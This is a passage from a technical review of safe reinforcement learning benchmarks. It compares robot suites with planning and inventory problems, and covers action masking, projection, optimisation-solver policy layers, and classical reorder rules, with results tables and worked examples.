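A speed limit is an odd test of exploration, though, because the designer knows it in advance and can write it in one line. The robot hands have a similar constraint, which keeps one finger joint within 10 degrees of its middle position when the joint could move 20. These limits are as explicit as the capacity of a warehouse. Yuan, Hall and colleagues' *safe-control-gym* (2021) even lets users look up a robot's equations of motion and constraints in symbolic form, and adds repeatable disturbances to controls and measurements. So robot tasks can have known models too, and the case for testing on robots depends mainly on the cluttered navigation tasks.

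### Robot benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Safety-Gymnasium is still the usual choice. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses it as a standard testbed for a method that aims to keep training safe, and Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Their own suite runs the physics on a graphics processor and reaches a peak speed 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, so a full evaluation that would have taken close to a year takes two weeks.

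They trained seven safe algorithms for 500 million steps on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and no algorithm was best in every case. PPO-Lagrangian stayed under a cost of 25 in 96 per cent of the 24 cases but had the best reward among the safe policies in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy exceeds the cost limit, had the best reward among the safe policies in eight cases and was safe in 71 per cent. With camera images as input, no algorithm, including PPO without any constraint, learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks.

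Tomilin and colleagues also give good reasons to be careful with older rankings. With three training runs per task, the number Ray and colleagues used, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 40 per cent of the mean to either side, compared with 22 per cent for five runs. Changing one ordinary PPO setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on a box-pushing task from no more than 34 to about 81, which put it ahead of an algorithm that had been beating it.

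Other new suites cover different risks. *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage during robot manipulation, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) is for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

*CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its final version has an average cost below 25 per episode, and reports violations during training in an appendix. This is reasonable for people who train in simulation. But Safety Gym's makers built it to address accidents during training, and they expected training to happen in the real world. Faster simulators move research away from that. A physical robot making 20 decisions a second would have to run day and night for more than nine months to complete 500 million steps.

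### Is there anything dangerous to discover in a planning problem?

Planning problems look like the wrong test if the danger lies in exploring an unknown world. The designer already knows the constraints, such as the minimum batch, the tank capacity and the maintenance deadline. A solver can use them to produce a plan without breaking anything. An engineer who distrusts a learned policy can check each action against the same constraints before the plant carries it out. Accidents during training happen only in the simulator, whose constraints are correct because they come from the same specification.

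The learning algorithm isn't given that file, so CPO starts with no more knowledge of a minimum batch size than of a vase in a robot's path. Planning problems therefore test whether an algorithm can learn constraints by trial and error, but they don't give a reason to learn them that way on a real plant.

The natural reply is that real operations involve events that no data file lists in advance, such as machine failures, changes in demand and workers calling in sick. Ramanujam and colleagues mention variable renewable generation, equipment failures and changing markets, but say they kept mostly to deterministic problems because existing algorithms already struggle with those. Ray and colleagues themselves list power grid management among the settings where exploration could do harm.

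Whether this answers the objection depends on how much the planner knows about the uncertainty. If compressors fail at random but the planner knows the odds, the policy can learn about failures safely in a simulator. Exploration becomes dangerous when the planner doesn't know the odds, or when they change after training.

### Adding random machine failures

The planning suite has one direct comparison, between two versions of its scheduling and maintenance environment. In both, a gas plant runs three compressors for 31 days, and each compressor needs service before it has run for a certain number of days. This deadline is fixed in SchedMaintEnv-v0. In SchedMaintEnv-v1, the environment draws it at the start of each episode, with equal probability, from the v0 deadline, one day earlier, and two days earlier. The policy's input includes the days since the last service but not the deadline.

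The table gives the average cost that Ramanujam and colleagues measured over ten episodes after training. The budget is 25.

| Algorithm | Fixed failure time (v0) | Random failure time (v1) |
|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | 19.85 | 21.35 |
| CPO | 29.59 | 7.88 |
| OnCRPO | 25.56 | 103.21 |
| FOCOPS | 616 | 962 |
| P3O | 752 | 939 |
| SACPID | 11,461 | 8,600 |
| SACLag | 11,461 | 11,521 |
| DDPGLag | 11,676 | 11,676 |

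Ramanujam and colleagues observe that most algorithms behaved much the same in both versions. The two clearest exceptions were OnCRPO, whose cost quadrupled, and CPO, whose cost fell by nearly three quarters, from just over the budget to well under it. Randomness shouldn't make a maintenance problem easier, so the fall in CPO's cost looks like ordinary variation between training runs. The rise in OnCRPO's cost could be ordinary variation too.

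The results are probably similar because the random problem amounts to the old one with an earlier deadline. Suppose a compressor can run for 20 days. In the random version it fails on day 18, 19 or 20, so a policy that moves its deadline two days earlier and always services the compressor by day 18 never has a failure, as long as the minimum gap between services allows that. DDPGLag's reward and cost agree to two decimal places across the versions, as one would expect if its policy never let a compressor run long enough for the change to matter. A policy that misses the deadline incurs a cost, and the environment then sends the compressor for service anyway.

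The comparison has a bigger limitation as an answer to the robot researchers. The algorithms trained on the same odds they later faced and had all of training to learn them, so even much wilder failures would not have made this a test of exploring an unfamiliar plant.

### Shifting data and surprise disruptions

SustainGym, the suite of energy problems, comes closer on this point. According to Ramanujam and colleagues, its environments, which include electric vehicle charging and data centre scheduling, have distribution shifts, where the data a policy receives in use differ from its training data. For example, a policy trained to charge cars on one year's arrivals might overload a cable when more cars turn up the next year. But SustainGym has no separate cost signal, so a drop in reward after a shift could come from overloaded cables or just from expensive electricity. To test safety under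 a shift, it would need to count violations.

Sanoja (2026), *SkillChain-Gym*, provides better evidence that surprise matters. It simulates a factory where four workers make two products over 60 shifts. A worker can make a product only if their level in the relevant skill is at least 0.6. An hour of training raises that level by 0.05 but takes an hour away from production, and forgetting reduces the level by half a per cent each shift. In one scenario, customers start ordering a product that nobody has the skill to make. Someone starting from zero needs at least 12 hours of training, so with eight-hour shifts the factory can't make any of it before the third shift.

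Sanoja compared adaptive policies, which train workers when they detect a coming shortage, with a fixed plan that spends 80 hours on training in the first five shifts and does not adjust to later events. When the forecast included the new product, the adaptive policies won all 50 paired runs. When the product was a surprise, the best adaptive policy won 23 and lost 27. Against a fixed plan with 40 hours of training, that same policy won 32 of 50 runs when the forecast included the product and only 1 of 50 when it didn't.

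Spare capacity made just as much difference. After a surprise that left no spare labour, this adaptive policy returned the backlog to its earlier level in 3 of 50 runs. With two spare hours of labour per shift, it did so in 49 of 50.

Sanoja points out that the fixed plan had an advantage, because it trains exactly the skills that the scenarios can call for, and a real planner wouldn't know which those are. Still, withholding information changed which policy did best. The maintenance comparison showed no sign of this. Every policy in these experiments is a hand-written rule, and Sanoja leaves learned policies to future work. The experiments also model harm only as a backlog, which the reward counts as money.

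### An experiment that could settle it

The maintenance environment would be a good place to test whether planning problems can measure safe exploration. Each algorithm could first train without a time limit on a plant whose compressors run for 20 days between services. It would then move to a second plant, where the compressors last somewhere between 8 and 20 days, and neither the policy nor the training simulator contains the true figure. The second plant would need to provide a warning sign, such as rising power use, because otherwise the algorithm could find the limit only by breaking a compressor. The score would be the cost rate from the first day on the new plant, so that early failures count in full. Ray and colleagues suggest a similar transfer for robots, from a lightly cluttered room to a crowded one.

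A second set of runs should give the policies the true figures for the new plant. The difference in cost between the informed and uninformed runs would show how much cost comes from having to discover those figures. If the difference is close to zero, the problem contains nothing dangerous to discover, and the robot researchers are right about it. It would also be worth running a simple rule that starts with very frequent service and lengthens the interval until the warning sign appears. If that rule leads to no failures and loses little reward, the plant doesn't need a safe exploration algorithm.

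Researchers should also run the same algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, with at least five training runs each and preferably ten, because the results vary so much. If the algorithms that break few compressors also hit few vases, planning problems capture at least part of what the robot tests measure. If the two rankings are unrelated, researchers who care about exploration will still need the robot tests.

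## The case for building the constraints into the policy

The hidden compressor lifetimes in that experiment are unusual, because in most planning problems the designer knows every limit before training starts. If a generator can't run at 20 megawatts, there seems to be little point in letting a neural network choose 20 megawatts thousands of times and penalizing it each time. Researchers who take this view restrict the policy to feasible actions, so it only has to learn which of them is best.

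### What goes wrong with penalties

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared removing invalid actions with penalizing them in a small strategy game where a worker harvests resources and carries them to a base. Each order must name the square of the unit that will carry it out. Usually only two squares hold such a unit, so a random choice is valid with probability 2/16 on a 4×4 map and 2/576 on a 24×24 map. When the program removed the invalid squares from the options, the policy earned the full reward of 40 on all four map sizes. With a penalty of 0.01 per invalid order, it also earned 40 on the smallest map, but no more than 1 on any larger map. A penalty of 1 was worse still. On the smallest map, the policy learned to give no invalid orders but harvested nothing.

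Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe a less obvious problem. If an action is invalid in nearly every state the policy visits, training keeps lowering its probability. The network uses the same weights for all states, so the probability also falls in states where the action is valid, before the policy has ever reached them. For a simplified network with $n$ actions, they prove that after $T$ training steps

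$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $s^*$ is an unvisited state in which action $a$ is valid, and $K_T$ is the accumulated downward push from the visited states. They observed this in Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, where the action "descend" works only on a staircase. Its probability on a staircase fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. A factory that can service its machine only in one rare window could have the same trouble, since the policy may have unlearned maintenance by the time the window opens.

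The damage is sometimes temporary. With the largest network in Craftax, the policy without a mask eventually earned 43.9, compared with 45.6 with one, so the mask mainly saved training time. Penalties fail completely when valid actions are so rare that the policy hardly ever finds a reward. Neither study tried a Lagrangian method, whose penalty can start at zero, which might allow more early exploration.

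### Masking, scaling and projection

*Action masking* changes the scores that a policy network gives to possible actions. The softmax function turns scores $l_i$ into probabilities $e^{l_i}/\sum_j e^{l_j}$. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions that all score 1, so each has probability 0.25. If the third is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number such as $-10^8$, and the probabilities become 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/3. Suppose the policy takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Training then adjusts the scores in the direction of the gradient, which is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The third score doesn't change, so the action doesn't become less likely in states where it is valid. Huang and Ontañón also prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy.

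A mask suits yes/no decisions, such as whether to start a batch in a reactor, and is common in job-shop scheduling and routing with time windows. It also gives the policy an ordinary way to leave the reactor idle, which the printed formula for the resource task network lacks.

Masking is harder when actions are quantities. Suppose a warehouse reorders two products, and a delivery can hold 10 units altogether and at most 5 of the first product. The policy's order targets are 8 units of the first and 6 of the second, which exceed both limits. If orders are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a mask can handle the 121 possible pairs, of which 51 are feasible. But if ten products share the 10 units, there are 184,756 feasible combinations even without limits on single products, and the network needs an output for each. If quantities can be fractional, the combinations can't be listed at all.

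*Scaling* multiplies the whole order by one factor. The shared capacity allows a factor of 10/14, about 0.71, and the limit on the first product allows 5/8, or 0.625. The smaller factor gives (5, 3.75). This takes two divisions and no solver, but it leaves 1.25 units of capacity unused even though the second product is 2.25 units short of its target.

Much of the waste comes from shrinking the order towards zero. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ray mask, which scales actions towards a point inside the safe set. If that point is (2.5, 4), the order becomes about (5, 4.9). Neither version works with a minimum batch size, because shrinking a batch can take it below the minimum.

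*Projection* finds the feasible order nearest to the targets:

$$\min_{x_1,x_2\ge 0}\ (x_1-8)^2+(x_2-6)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1\le 5,\quad x_1+x_2\le 10 .$$

Cutting each target by 2 would give (6, 4), which fits the shared capacity but exceeds the limit on the first product. Lowering the first product to 5 leaves room for 5 of the second, so the answer is a full delivery of (5, 5).

The nearest feasible order may not be the most profitable. If each missing unit of the first product reduces profit by 1 and each missing unit of the second reduces it by 3, the projected order loses 3 + 3 = 6, whereas (4, 6) loses only 4. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that projecting the choice of an otherwise optimal policy can be suboptimal for this reason. For algorithms that learn the value of each action, they recommend choosing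 the safe action with the highest value. For algorithms that train the policy by gradient steps, they derive a gradient that accounts for the projection, so the policy can learn to propose (4, 6), which the projection leaves unchanged.

Walter and colleagues point out that a policy trained without a safeguard may come to rely on unsafe actions, and may then perform badly or fail when a safeguard added after training blocks those actions.

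### An optimisation solver as the last layer

The most powerful mechanism makes a solver the last layer of the policy. The network outputs a score for each part of the decision, and the solver finds the feasible action with the highest total score. With scores $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for a unit of each product, it solves

$$\max_{x_1,x_2\ge 0}\ \theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1\le 5,\quad x_1+x_2\le 10 .$$

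Scores of (3, 2) lead to the order (5, 5), and scores of (2, 3) lead to (0, 10). The same design also works for choosing a delivery route or a set of jobs, because a solver can enforce rules that no scaling factor could.

With one score per product, though, the solver returns a corner of the feasible set. The corners here are (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), so no set of scores makes the better order, (4, 6), the only optimum. One remedy is to write each quantity in binary and score each digit separately, which makes every whole-number order reachable.

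In an early version of this approach, *Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions*, Delarue, Anderson and Tjandraatmadja (2020) trained a small network to estimate the distance still to drive after each route. A mixed-integer program then chose the next route by minimising the sum of its length and that estimate, subject to the truck's capacity. On 50 standard instances with 32 to 78 cities, the total distance was on average 1.7 per cent longer than with OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software.

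### How Structured Reinforcement Learning trains through a solver

Hoppe, Baty and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making*, train a policy with a solver layer from experience, without examples of good decisions. This is difficult because the solver gives ordinary training no useful gradient. Suppose the network's scores for the two products are (1.9, 2.0), which lead to the order (0, 10). Raising the first score to 1.95 leads to the same order and the same reward. Once the first score passes 2.0, the order jumps to (5, 5). The gradient is therefore zero except at such jumps, where it doesn't exist, so the algorithm can't use it to detect that the first score was nearly high enough.

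Structured Reinforcement Learning (SRL) gets around this by trying nearby scores. It adds random noise to the score vector, 40 times in most of the experiments, and runs the solver on each noisy copy. Say 16 copies produce the order (5, 5) and 24 produce (0, 10). A second network, the *critic*, estimates the total future reward of each candidate. SRL then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with higher estimates:

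$$\hat a=\sum_{a'}a'\,\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a''}\exp\big(Q(s,a'')/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $Q$ is the critic's estimate, the sums run over all 40 candidates, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour candidates with higher estimates. If the critic's estimate is 60 for (5, 5) and 50 for (0, 10), and $\tau=10$, the 16 copies of (5, 5) receive 64 per cent of the weight, and the target $\hat a$ is about (3.2, 6.8). The warehouse never orders this mixture, which is used only to train the network.

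The last step adjusts the scores to fit the target, using the *Fenchel–Young loss*:

$$\mathcal L(\theta;\hat a)=\max_a\big(\langle\theta,a\rangle-\Omega(a)\big)-\big(\langle\theta,\hat a\rangle-\Omega(\hat a)\big).$$

The product $\langle\theta,a\rangle$ is the total score of action $a$, and $\Omega$ smooths the solver's problem so its answer changes gradually with the scores. The loss measures how far the target falls short of being the best answer to the smoothed problem. Its gradient is the solver's average answer under noise minus the target. If a fresh batch of noisy copies again splits 40 to 60, the average answer is (2, 8). A training step therefore raises the first score and lowers the second, in the direction (1.2, −1.2), which brings the network closer to ordering (5, 5).

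Hoppe and colleagues tested SRL on six problems. Three need only one decision per instance: finding a path across a map from its image, sequencing 50 to 100 jobs on one machine, and assigning vehicles to 25 tasks with random delays. The other three need a series of decisions: dispatching vehicles as customers appear, choosing which 4 of 20 items to show a shopper, and steering a robot to a moving target when each path affects later travel expenses. The solver is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm for the map and robot problems, sorting for the job and shop problems, a linear program for vehicle assignment, and a mixed-integer program for vehicle dispatch.

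The table gives average results on test instances over ten training runs. Lower is better in every row except the one for the shop display, which shows revenue.

| Problem | Expert | Greedy rule | Imitation | PPO | SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path on a map | 29.8 | 43.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 | 30.6 |
| Jobs on one machine | 152,670 | 168,738 | 154,399 | 162,892 | 154,388 |
| Vehicles with random delays | 6,670 | 7,038 | 6,701 | 14,610 | 6,695 |
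| Vehicles with arriving customers | 25.5 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 32.5 | 27.3 |
| Shop display (revenue) | 583.2 | 484.1 | 519.2 | 313.1 | 555.3 |
| Robot and moving target | 1,284.9 | 1,574.4 | 1,253.5 | 3,683.9 | 280.2 |

On four problems, SRL roughly matched a policy trained to imitate the expert, and it did clearly better on the shop display and the robot. It did better on the robot because the expert there minimises only the immediate travel expense, while SRL learned to choose paths that keep the expense of later trips low. In the problem with arriving customers, the expert is given every future arrival in advance, so no real policy could be expected to match it.

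These results show that a solver layer needs a suitable training method. PPO had the same solver layer but still did worse than the greedy rule on four of the six problems. It treated the solver as part of the environment, where the jumps make the reward a very rough guide. Because PPO also took only feasible actions, the results don't show that building in the constraints beats penalties.

### Sampling directions instead of actions

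After training, SRL always takes the same action in a given state. *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (Kong, Satish and colleagues, 2026) introduces LSFlow, a policy that can randomise while a solver still guarantees feasibility. LSFlow samples the scores at random and passes them to the solver.

Doubling all the scores never changes the solver's answer, so only their direction matters. With two products, the possible directions form a circle, and with more they form a sphere. Directions between 0 and 45 degrees, measured from the first product's axis towards the second's, lead to the order (5, 5), and those between 45 and 180 degrees lead to (0, 10). The rest lead to (0, 0) or (5, 0). A policy that picks a direction from the first range with probability 0.3 and from the second with probability 0.7 orders (5, 5) in 30 per cent of cases. Kong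 and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution over directions can reproduce any random choice among finitely many feasible actions, provided all the decision variables are yes/no.

To sample a direction, LSFlow starts at a random point on the sphere and follows a path whose velocity comes from a neural network. This technique is *flow matching*, which researchers also use to generate images. During training, LSFlow draws directions from the current policy and weights each by $\exp(\tilde Q/\lambda)$, where $\tilde Q$ is a critic's estimate of the direction's value. It then refits the network so that directions with large weights become more likely. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the update favor directions with high estimated value more strongly.

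This critic scores the direction rather than the resulting action, so the policy update doesn't call the solver. On the scheduling task, one update took less than a second, compared with about six minutes for a critic that scored actions. LSFlow calls the solver once each time it acts in the environment. The value of a direction still jumps at 45 degrees, so training averages it over nearby directions. Moderate averaging worked best in the experiments, because too little left the estimates unstable and too much hid real differences between directions.

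Kong and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks with random dynamics. In the intervention task, the policy repeatedly chooses which members of a population to help. SEQUOIA puts its value network inside a mixed-integer program, much as Delarue and colleagues did. The sampling method draws 100 feasible actions and takes the one with the highest value according to its critic.

| Method | Scheduling | Routing | Assignment | Intervention | Average training time |
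|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 16.89 | 18.29 | 22.25 | 15.16 | 0.52 hours |
| SEQUOIA | 24.00 | 20.99 | 32.99 | 10.84 | 9.11 hours |
| SRL | 24.50 | 25.32 | 28.46 | 13.36 | 3.89 hours |
| LSFlow | 28.85 | 28.51 | 35.93 | 17.21 | 1.29 hours |

LSFlow's average reward is 20.6 per cent higher than SRL's, and LSFlow trained about three times as fast. Its reward is 9 to 18 per cent higher than that of the best competing method on each task, though the reported spreads overlap on routing and assignment. The best competing method on the intervention task was the simple sampling method.

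They also tried a public-health problem on four real contact networks. At each step, a health worker tests a limited number of people for a sexually transmitted infection, choosing only from contacts of people already tested. LSFlow found more cases than SRL for the same number of tests on the chlamydia and gonorrhoea networks, and about as many on the HIV network. On the syphilis network, LSFlow found more cases early on, but SRL caught up as testing expanded.

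Kong and colleagues attribute the gains to the policy's randomness. That is plausible, but their main ablations change the sphere, the averaging and the critic without removing the randomness, and SRL also explores at random while it trains. Randomness could also help under an expected-cost budget, where the best policy may need to be random, but these experiments had no such budget.

### When many proposals lead to one action

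A safeguard can hide useful information from the learning algorithm. In the warehouse, the projection turns (8, 6), (9, 9) and (20, 6) into the same order, (5, 5), with the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and studies how it affects two ways of training.

The first treats the projection as part of the environment. The critic then receives equal rewards for all three proposals, so its estimate is flat in that region and gives a policy that proposes (20, 6) no gradient towards sensible orders. The alternative treats the projection as part of the policy and computes gradients through it. At the corner (5, 5), a small change in the proposal doesn't change the projected order, so the whole gradient vanishes. A proposal of (4, 9) is projected to (2.5, 7.5), on the edge where only the shared capacity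 binds. The algorithm can still learn there to exchange one product for the other, but it can't learn whether to order less of both.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the projection is in the environment or in the policy. For A2C, which has a randomised policy and a critic that evaluates only states, every update is also identical. The updates differ for TD3, whose policy is deterministic. Without any remedy, TD3 usually did better with the projection in the environment, and several runs with it in the policy failed to converge. This is probably because a learned critic is never perfectly flat, so its errors leave some slope to follow, while the gradient through the projection always loses the blocked directions.

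The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Before weighting, the penalty is 10 for the proposal (8, 6) and 32 for (9, 9), so the critic can assign them different values. For a projection inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues train a separate critic to predict these penalties over the rest of the episode. They also test a simpler penalty that covers only the current step. On a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system, the better of these two variants always did at least as well as the environment version with penalties, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

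This approach is meant to replace penalties but still needs one, though only to help the policy learn. If the penalty's weight is wrong, the policy may earn less reward, but the executed action is still feasible. The correction cost in the planning suite's resource task network serves a similar purpose.

Walter and colleagues want a safeguard to preserve every direction of the gradient and to intervene as little as possible. Scaling can make these goals conflict. A ray mask can keep different proposals distinct by shrinking all of them, but this also changes orders that were already feasible.

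The results on projection may not carry over to planning problems with yes/no choices. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the set of safe actions is convex, which guarantees that each proposed action has a single nearest safe action. If a generator can either be off or run at 40 to 100 megawatts, its set of feasible outputs is not convex, and a proposal of 20 megawatts is equally close to 0 and 40. Finding the nearest feasible action for many generators requires solving a mixed-integer program.

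### Slow solvers and missing constraints

Solver layers also take time. SRL calls its solver up to 61 times per update, compared with twice for PPO, and took 31 minutes to train on the problem with arriving customers, compared with 3 for PPO. LSFlow removes most of those calls, but both methods still need the solver for every decision after training. That weakens the argument that a trained policy can respond to a new forecast with a single pass through a network.

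The reply is that the solver in the last layer solves an easier problem than a solver that plans the whole horizon, because it decides only one step and the learned scores account for what might happen later. Dijkstra's algorithm and sorting, for example, are very fast. Delarue and colleagues also rely on this difference, because choosing one good route is much easier than planning all the routes together. The reply is convincing when the single step is easy. But if each hour's decision for a large grid is already a hard mixed-integer program, a solver layer may be too slow for the same reason as the original solver.

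A constraint missing from the model is a more serious worry, because a solver enforces only the constraints it is given. Kong and colleagues warn that misspecified constraints could lead to unintended or inequitable outcomes. Arizona's road model could allow two parallel routes to be dug up at once, and putting a neural network in front of it would not have closed that gap. A penalty can't cover a rule that nobody thought of either, but it can cover harm that people can measure even if they can't easily write it as a formula, such as a product that fails a quality test.

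Even a complete list of rules may not be enough if the policy checks them one step at a time. Gros and colleagues distinguish actions that satisfy the limits now from actions that also leave a way to satisfy them at every later step. In the three-week factory, for example, a mask that checks only week 1 would let the policy make 50 units that week, and it would then miss an order whatever it did next. The safe set has to exclude such actions, and computing it can be as hard as the planning problem itself.

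### Does the test still measure safety?

If the mask or solver is exact and looks far enough ahead, every policy has zero cost, even one that picks feasible actions at random. Zabounidis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a perfect model of feasibility reduces a CMDP to an ordinary MDP. The benchmark can then rank algorithms only by reward, which on the planning suite's deterministic problems means the gap to the solver's optimum.

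A plant manager wants to prevent tank overflows and has no reason to care whether the network or the mask does it. But the mask makes the test useless to a researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm can learn to respect limits.

A policy trained with a mask may learn little about the rules and perform badly once the mask is removed. In Craftax, the masked policy's reward fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Huang and Ontañón found a smaller drop, from 40 to between 17 and 34 depending on the map. This may be partly because their mask covered only the choice of units and targets, so the policy had already learned to handle some invalid orders itself.

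Zabounidis and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training the network to predict which actions are valid, with the true mask as the training target. Using these predictions in place of the mask, the policy scored 43.2. This matters when a simulator provides the exact set of valid actions but the real machine doesn't, and much less for a warehouse whose capacity is already in a data file.

A planning benchmark could still measure learned safety if it enforced some limits and left the policy to learn others. In unit commitment, for example, a mask could enforce the minimum on and off times, while the cost counted only overloaded power lines. A random policy would no longer have zero cost, and an algorithm could lower its cost only by learning which combinations of generators overload the lines.

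## The case for solvers and simple rules

A learned policy can satisfy every constraint and still run a warehouse worse than the rule or solver the planner already uses. The policy matters to the planner only if it beats those methods. Ranking eight safe learning algorithms against each other is therefore of limited interest, because all eight may perform worse than a simple rule with two parameters.

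### Reorder rules

A reorder rule uses the *inventory position*, which is the stock on hand plus the stock on order, minus unfilled customer orders. Under an (s,S) rule, when the position falls to s or below, the warehouse orders enough to raise it to S. Under an (r,Q) rule, it orders a fixed quantity Q when the position falls to r or below. Under a base-stock policy, it orders enough in every period to bring the position back up to a fixed target.

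Suppose the inventory position is 18, the triggers s and r are both 20, S and the base-stock target are both 100, and Q is 80. The (s,S) rule and the base-stock policy order 82 units, and the (r,Q) rule orders 80. At a position of 95, only the base-stock policy orders. Waiting to order makes sense when each delivery has a fixed charge, and fixed lots suit goods that come in full containers.

Balaji, Bell-Masterson and colleagues (2019), in *ORL*, set the base-stock target with a standard formula. It uses the sale price $p$, the purchase price $c$, the penalty $k$ for each lost sale, the charge $h$ for holding a unit for one period, and a discount factor $\gamma$:

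$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{p-\gamma c+k}{p-\gamma c+k+h}.$$

The target should cover all demand during the delivery time with probability CR. With $p=50$, $c=25$, $k=5$, $h=0.5$ and no discounting, CR is 30/30.5, or about 0.984. If customers want 100 units a week on average and deliveries take five weeks, average demand over that time is 500 units. For Poisson demand, a standard model of random arrivals, the target is about 548. A warehouse with 460 units in stock or on the way would order 88. The formula is exact if customers wait for late goods and approximate if they go elsewhere.

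In a supply chain with several stages, a stage's *echelon* inventory is its own stock plus everything further down the chain, including goods in transit. The review *Operational Research* (2023) recounts Clark and Scarf's 1960 proof that, when each stage supplies only the next, it is optimal for each stage to order enough to raise its echelon inventory to a target. The proof assumes that orders that can't be met from stock are filled later and that placing an order has no fixed cost.

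Researchers are still proving guarantees for harder cases. *A 5/3 Guarantee for Echelon Stock (R,nQ) Policies* (2026) proves that the cost of a rule that orders whole numbers of lots in a two-stage supply chain is at most 5/3 of the lowest possible. *A 5/2 Guarantee for Echelon Stock (s,S) Policies in One-Warehouse Multi-Retailer Systems* (2026) proves a looser bound of 5/2 for one warehouse that supplies several shops. These are worst-case bounds, so the rules may do much better on a typical problem.

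### Planning with a solver when demand is uncertain

Suppose a shop places one order for a festival. Each unit costs 1 to buy and sells for 5, unsold units are worthless, and demand will be either 50 or 150 with equal probability. A solver that plans for the average demand orders 100 and earns 275 on average. A solver that considers both possibilities orders 150 and earns 350 on average, because a missed sale loses the shop more than an unsold unit does. If the shop knew the demand in advance, it would earn 400 on average, which researchers call an *oracle* result.

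Deterministic rolling-horizon optimisation plans for the average. The solver plans the next several periods as if the forecast were certain, the factory carries out the first step, and the solver plans again from the new state. Replanning corrects many errors, but each plan leaves no margin for surprises.

*Stochastic programming* accounts for several possible futures at once. In the multi-stage form, the solver builds a tree in which each branch is a different course of demand. Later decisions may differ between branches, but today's must be the same in all of them, since the planner doesn't know which branch will happen. With three possible demand levels a week, the tree has 59,049 paths after ten weeks, so in practice the solver works with a sample of them.

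### Early comparisons with learned policies

Balaji and colleagues at Amazon compared learned policies with established methods on three problems and found the learned policies competitive or better on all of them. One problem was packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible while the items arrive one at a time. The simple Best Fit rule puts each item into the fullest bin with enough room. On a mix of items that can't fill bins neatly, the learned policy wasted 880 units of space, compared with 1,314 for Best Fit. On two other mixes, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

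The learned policies could be brittle. In a version with smaller bins, a policy trained on one mix of items scored about −57,000 on another mix, where a rule called Sum of Squares scored −50.

In Balaji and colleagues' delivery problem, a driver chooses which restaurant orders to accept and in what sequence to deliver them. On the smallest map with few orders, the learned policy earned 838, while a mixed-integer program, re-solved as orders came in, earned 596. But the program planned only for orders that had already come in, whereas the learned policy could learn where orders tend to appear and wait nearby. Balaji and colleagues left solvers that anticipate future orders to later work, so the result is stronger evidence for anticipating orders than for using a learned policy.

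or-gym followed in 2020 with similar comparisons. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Problem | Learned policy | Simple rule | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a knapsack, all items known | 1,072 | 1,368 | 1,419 |
| Filling a knapsack, items arrive one by one | 309 | 262 | 531 |
| Placing computing jobs on machines | −511 | −556 | −439 |
| Four-stage supply chain | 439 | 361 to 388 | 508 |

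The learned policy beat the simple rule on the three problems with uncertainty, and the solver had the best result in every row of the table. The solver's 531 was presumably computed with all the items given in advance, which would make it an oracle result. But in the supply chain problem, the solver planned with only the average demand and still beat the learned policy by 16 per cent.

The supply-chain result also makes learning look slightly better than it is. An episode lasts 30 days and leftover stock is worthless, so the learned policy ran its stock down towards the end while the base-stock policies kept refilling theirs. A real supply chain keeps running after day 30, so empty shelves that day would hurt sales the next.

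The library's investment problem is more relevant to safe reinforcement learning. Its baseline was robust optimisation, which plans for prices near the bad end of their range. The learned policy ended with more money on average, but its bad runs were worse than the baseline's.

### A two-number rule in the safe learning suite

Ramanujam and colleagues tested two reorder rules in their own inventory environment, a network with eleven ordering routes. The (r,Q) rule earned 10,949, which is 2.8 per cent less than the optimum of 11,266. The best safe learning algorithm, OnCRPO, earned 7,599. On these figures, the (r,Q) rule is the obvious choice for running this supply chain.

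The (s,S) rule earned only 7,610, about the same as OnCRPO. This is odd, because (s,S) behaves almost identically to the fixed-quantity rule if both have the same trigger and Q equals S minus s. The only difference is that (s,S) orders slightly more when the position has fallen below the trigger. The gap of more than 3,000 between the two rules therefore probably comes from the choice of parameters. If tuning matters that much for a rule with two parameters, the learned policies may have had room for improvement too.

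The comparison is also incomplete, because Ramanujam and colleagues report a constraint cost of zero for OnCRPO but do not report one for either rule. If the (r,Q) rule sometimes ordered more than a route allows, part of its lead came from exceeding limits that the learned policy stayed within. Running both rules through the same cost function would show whether this happened.

The result covers only one of the nine environments, and these rules were designed for inventory problems like that one. No two-number rule will schedule five generators with minimum on and off times. But unlike the solver's optimum, a simple rule shows whether a planner could have earned the missing reward without learning.

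### Thirty methods on the same supply chains

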